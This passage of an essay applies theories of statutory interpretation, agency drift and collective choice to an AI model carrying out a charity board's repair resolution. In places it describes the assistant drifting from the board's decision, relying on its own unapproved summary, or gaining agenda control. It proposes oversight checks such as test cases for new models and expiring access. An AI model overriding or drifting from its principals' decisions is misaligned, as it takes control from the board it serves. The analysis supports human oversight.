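Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, proposes looking for what Congress decided instead of what it intended, just as lawyers can read a Supreme Court judgment without asking what nine justices jointly intended. For Nourse, the word "intent" mainly reminds judges that the decision belongs to Congress, and judges can find that decision by learning Congress's own rules. A later decision on the text outranks an earlier one. Remarks count most when they concern the disputed point and come close to the final choice of words. A description of a bill by its defeated opponents has no more authority than a dissenting opinion. So if Omar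 had warned the board that "repairing" would let Ruth rebuild every flat the charity owns, the assistant shouldn't use his warning to define what the resolution means.

Doerfler accepts one of Nourse's examples. When the House and Senate have agreed on the same wording, the committee that reconciles their bills may not alter it, so a court can presume that any new wording from that committee leaves the substance unchanged. Members adopted that rule and are bound by it. Doerfler objects that Nourse's other principles mostly show what some attentive member probably thought at the time.

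In *Legislative Intent*, McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast) also used the structure of the legislative process to interpret laws. One way to apply their approach is to ask whose agreement a text needed. The resolution needed both Ruth's vote and Lena's, so it couldn't have passed on a reading that either would have rejected. That counts against rebuilding the block. But if the assistant always used this test, members would start announcing strict conditions before every vote.

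Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft laws and found that they considered committee reports at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how legislators understand a bill. This fits the observation in *Good Intentions* that most members are generalists who take cues from the committee's experts when they vote. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, replies that members may learn about a bill from the report, but they choose to vote on the text. No survey can establish which of the two should count as the decision, because that depends on how we think legislative power should work. Manning's point also applies to a board, since the assistant can't determine which of Ruth, Omar and Lena's statements have authority by gathering more data about them.

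### Four policies for an assistant

These arguments suggest four ways to handle the block:

| Policy | What happens to the block | Who gains power | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | The assistant mends it for £50,000 | Whoever words the motion | Poor results in cases nobody foresaw |
| Follow an explanation the board adopted | It depends on the explanation | Whoever drafts the explanation | Members may not share a purpose to write down |
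| Infer a purpose | It depends on whose reasons the assistant weighs | The assistant and its developer | A guess passes for the board's decision |
| Return the question to the board | It waits for a vote | The current majority, and anyone who gains from delay | Reopening a settled decision |

Even following the text takes some judgment. Doerfler gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires the US president to end certain military operations within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war in 1941, but everyone understands that this doesn't count. Doerfler suggests reading a statute as if one imaginary author had written it, using only background that both legislators and the public could be expected to know. That would be a good rule for an assistant. The assistant may have seen Lena's private drafts and Ruth's messages about roofers, but the other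 members and the contractors haven't, so it shouldn't use them to interpret a resolution.

An explanation is most useful if the board votes on it together with the text. "We chose repairs to keep existing homes in use and avoid new construction" would have settled the question about the block. Without a vote, whoever writes the explanation can use it to bypass the board. In the survey, congressional drafters admitted that committee reports sometimes contain things they couldn't get into the statute. An assistant that wrote its own summary after the meeting and relied on it months later would be following its own account of the decision, which the board had never approved.

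Returning the question isn't neutral, though it seems the most respectful policy. Once Omar was satisfied about the cost, he and Ruth would vote for the new block. Lena, whose vote was essential to the resolution, would then end up with the building site she had voted to prevent.

A sensible assistant would combine these policies. It would start with the text and the background everyone shares, then turn to any explanation the board had adopted. If doubt remained about something cheap and easy to reverse, such as the colour of the tiles, it could choose and report its choice. The board can't undo a demolition, so the assistant should prop up the block's walls, set out the possible readings with their costs, and ask the board.

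### Drift by the agent and by later majorities

When an assistant carries out a resolution for years, its actions can gradually move away from what the board decided. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift when an agency does it. In 1989 the economist Murray Horn and Shepsle drew attention to coalitional drift, in which a later majority bends an old law to its own purposes. *A Race for the Regs* explains that a new majority may find it easier to redirect an agency through oversight and budgets than to overturn the law. On the charity's board, Ruth and Omar could leave the resolution in place and use every progress meeting to encourage the assistant to count more building as repair.

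Horn and Shepsle saw that protecting against one kind of drift can make the other worse. Close supervision by current members keeps an agent in line, but it also lets a later majority redirect the agent. An independent agent can protect the original deal from later majorities, but it has more room to drift on its own. Similarly, an assistant that could ignore Omar's hints could also more easily ignore a justified correction.

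AI adds a source of drift that human agents don't have. The developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and the new model may interpret "repairing" more broadly without any decision by the board. To catch this, the board could record its answers to doubtful cases and test each new model on those cases before switching. McNollgast and Rodriguez (2008) mention two ways legislators oversee agencies, which political scientists call police patrols and fire alarms. Police patrols are the legislators' own routine checks, and the board's test cases serve the same purpose. Fire alarms are complaints from people the agency affects. To allow for these, the charity could give tenants a phone number that reaches all three board members without going through the assistant.

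Sometimes the world changes while the agent and the majority stay the same. A rent reduction of £20 a month is worth only about £15 in today's money after ten years of 3% inflation. Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes a model in which requiring supermajorities for new laws works well with agency autonomy, because the agency can adapt a policy when circumstances change. For something as simple as inflation, the charity could write the adjustment into the resolution as a formula, so the assistant would need no extra discretion.

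### Reopening decisions and letting them expire

Deliberative bodies have long had rules that make decisions harder to reopen. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, only someone who voted on the winning side can normally move to reconsider a vote, and only soon afterwards. Later, the body can rescind the decision by a simple majority if members had advance notice of the motion. Without notice, it needs two-thirds of the votes or a majority of the entire membership. It can't rescind a decision that has already been carried out and can't be undone.

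These rules protect absent members, but they do little to stop a cycle. Any two majorities of the same body share at least one member, so if everyone votes, a new majority always includes someone who was on the winning side last time. On a board of three, two votes also meet every threshold for rescinding.

The British House of Commons has a stronger rule, which bars the same question from returning in the same session. In March 2019 the Speaker, John Bercow, used it to stop the government from holding a third vote on an unchanged Brexit deal. Eleven days later, the government put forward the withdrawal agreement without the accompanying political declaration, and lost again. A similar rule could protect the charity's repairs for a year. But someone would have to decide whether "repairs to the family flats only" was the same question, and if the assistant decided, it would gain some control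 over the agenda.

A resolution with an expiry date needs a majority to keep it in force, instead of a majority to end it. Each renewal vote is in effect a choice between the resolution and the default. If repairs are the default, a majority would renew a resolution for lower rents but not one for new flats. Expiry dates are especially useful for standing permissions, such as a spending limit, because software can go on using a permission long after everyone has forgotten granting it. They suit unfinished projects less well, since a resolution to repair a roof shouldn't lapse while the tiles are off. They also don't guarantee that a measure will end. The tax cuts that the US Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire after 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent.

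Before each renewal, the assistant should report how it has interpreted the resolution, what it has spent and which cases it found doubtful. It shouldn't treat silence as approval, because the members may not have read the report.

### The old majority or the new one

Suppose Lena's term ends and her successor ranks the plans as Omar does. A majority of the board now wants new flats, but the repairs resolution is still in force. Some legal theorists think only the intentions of the enacting legislature matter, because it passed the law. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* argues instead that intentions can justify how we apply a law only if they are fairly stable over time, since the enacting legislature may have been wrong about how its law would work later. McNollgast and Rodriguez distinguish observing that Congress tries to lock in benefits for the interests it favours from thinking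 that we should let it.

The assistant should probably keep mending roofs until the new majority passes another resolution. Omar and his ally can do that at the next meeting, so they lose little by waiting. If the assistant acted before they voted, Ruth would get no notice of the meeting and no chance to change their minds. The assistant would also have to guess at every shift of opinion on a board whose majority might still be cycling among the options.

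When the instruction leaves a gap, however, such as whether to rebuild the block, the current members should decide how to fill it. The old majority no longer exists, and the current members are responsible for what the charity does now. This allows some coalitional drift. The board can limit it by requiring any answer to fit the instruction's text, and by recording the answer as a new decision instead of as what the old board meant.

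Changing plans can be very expensive. Suppose the original board goes through its cycle once, and each plan uses up a quarter of the remaining money before the board replaces it. By the time the board returns to repairs, a £60,000 grant has shrunk to about £25,000.

Losses from switching can also end a cycle, which is one reason Lupia and McCubbins want models of voting to include them. When the members used gambles to score repairs, new flats and lower rents, Ruth and Omar each gained only one point by replacing lower rents with new flats. If switching itself takes more than one point from each member, on that member's own scale, lower rents will stay in place. If it takes more than two, repairs will stay in place as well, because Lena gains only two points by replacing them with lower rents. New flats will still be replaced unless switching takes more than eight points from each member.

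The assistant should therefore state the cost of any motion to replace a plan already under way, including cancellation fees and the value of wasted work. This information favors the existing plan, but omitting it would unfairly favor the change. The board should also set the dates for large payments itself, because paying early protects the old majority's decisions and paying late leaves more for the new majority to decide.

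### How control can pass to one member

In Anesi and Buisseret's model, a group that can rewrite its own rules eventually gives control to a single member, with probability one. *Collective Screening* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) explains why with a smaller, five-member example.

The group doesn't know the agent's costs when it makes an offer. Suppose five people want to hire a builder whose costs are equally likely to be £20,000 or £40,000, and who accepts any offer that covers them. The builder will certainly accept £40,000 but has only an even chance of accepting £20,000. Someone who values the work at £70,000 gains £30,000 from the higher offer and an average of £25,000 from the lower one, while someone who values it at £50,000 gains £10,000 and an average of £15,000, respectively. People who value the work at more than £60,000 therefore prefer the higher offer, at least if this is the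 only deal.

When more deals will follow, the low offer has another advantage, because the builder's answer reveals the costs. Once everybody knows the costs, all the members want to offer exactly that amount. This leaves less to disagree about, which protects members who might lose later votes. A member who will always be in control doesn't need this protection, so is more willing to make the safe offer.

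Suppose two members want the work urgently, two care much less, and the fifth is in between. Under majority rule, the fifth sides with the two who care less and prefer to gamble, but would make the safe offer if given permanent control. The urgent pair mostly want the work done now, so they join the fifth in voting to hand over control. The other two might try to prevent this by proposing that the urgent pair share control, but one of that pair may later hand control to the other for the same reason. Once one person has control, nobody else can change the rules.

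Because members' needs keep changing, a round like this will come sooner or later. If the chance were 2% each month, it would be slightly more likely than not to happen within three years. Requiring unanimity doesn't prevent it, because if everyone except one member wants the work urgently, they may all gain that day by giving that member control. Control can also be informal, since a member who has a veto and always proposes first gets their way under many voting rules.

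The theorem assumes that members care mainly about the present and that how much they value a deal varies widely from round to round. The agent's costs must also change from time to time, so that there is always something new to learn. The theorem further assumes that every deal is worth making and that the group can change its rules only through the rules already in force. Anesi and Buisseret point out that in other settings, learning more about the agent might increase conflict. The theorem doesn't cover bodies whose majorities cycle.

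The builder might hold out for a better price, but the charity's assistant normally doesn't, so the theorem gives no reason to predict that every board with an AI assistant will end up under one member's control. The theorem is more relevant when the assistant carries the board's offers to someone else, such as a roofing firm or a union. Even then, the assumption that members ignore the next round may be less realistic with a fast assistant, because members who make an offer every week have more reason to think ahead than members who make one a year.

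A board could still lose control in a similar way. Its members might give Ruth access to the assistant's settings for one urgent job, and those settings might include who is allowed to change them. In the model, the handover lasts because only the person in control can reverse it. The charity can prevent that by making such access expire after, say, a month, under a rule that Ruth can't edit and that software outside the assistant enforces.
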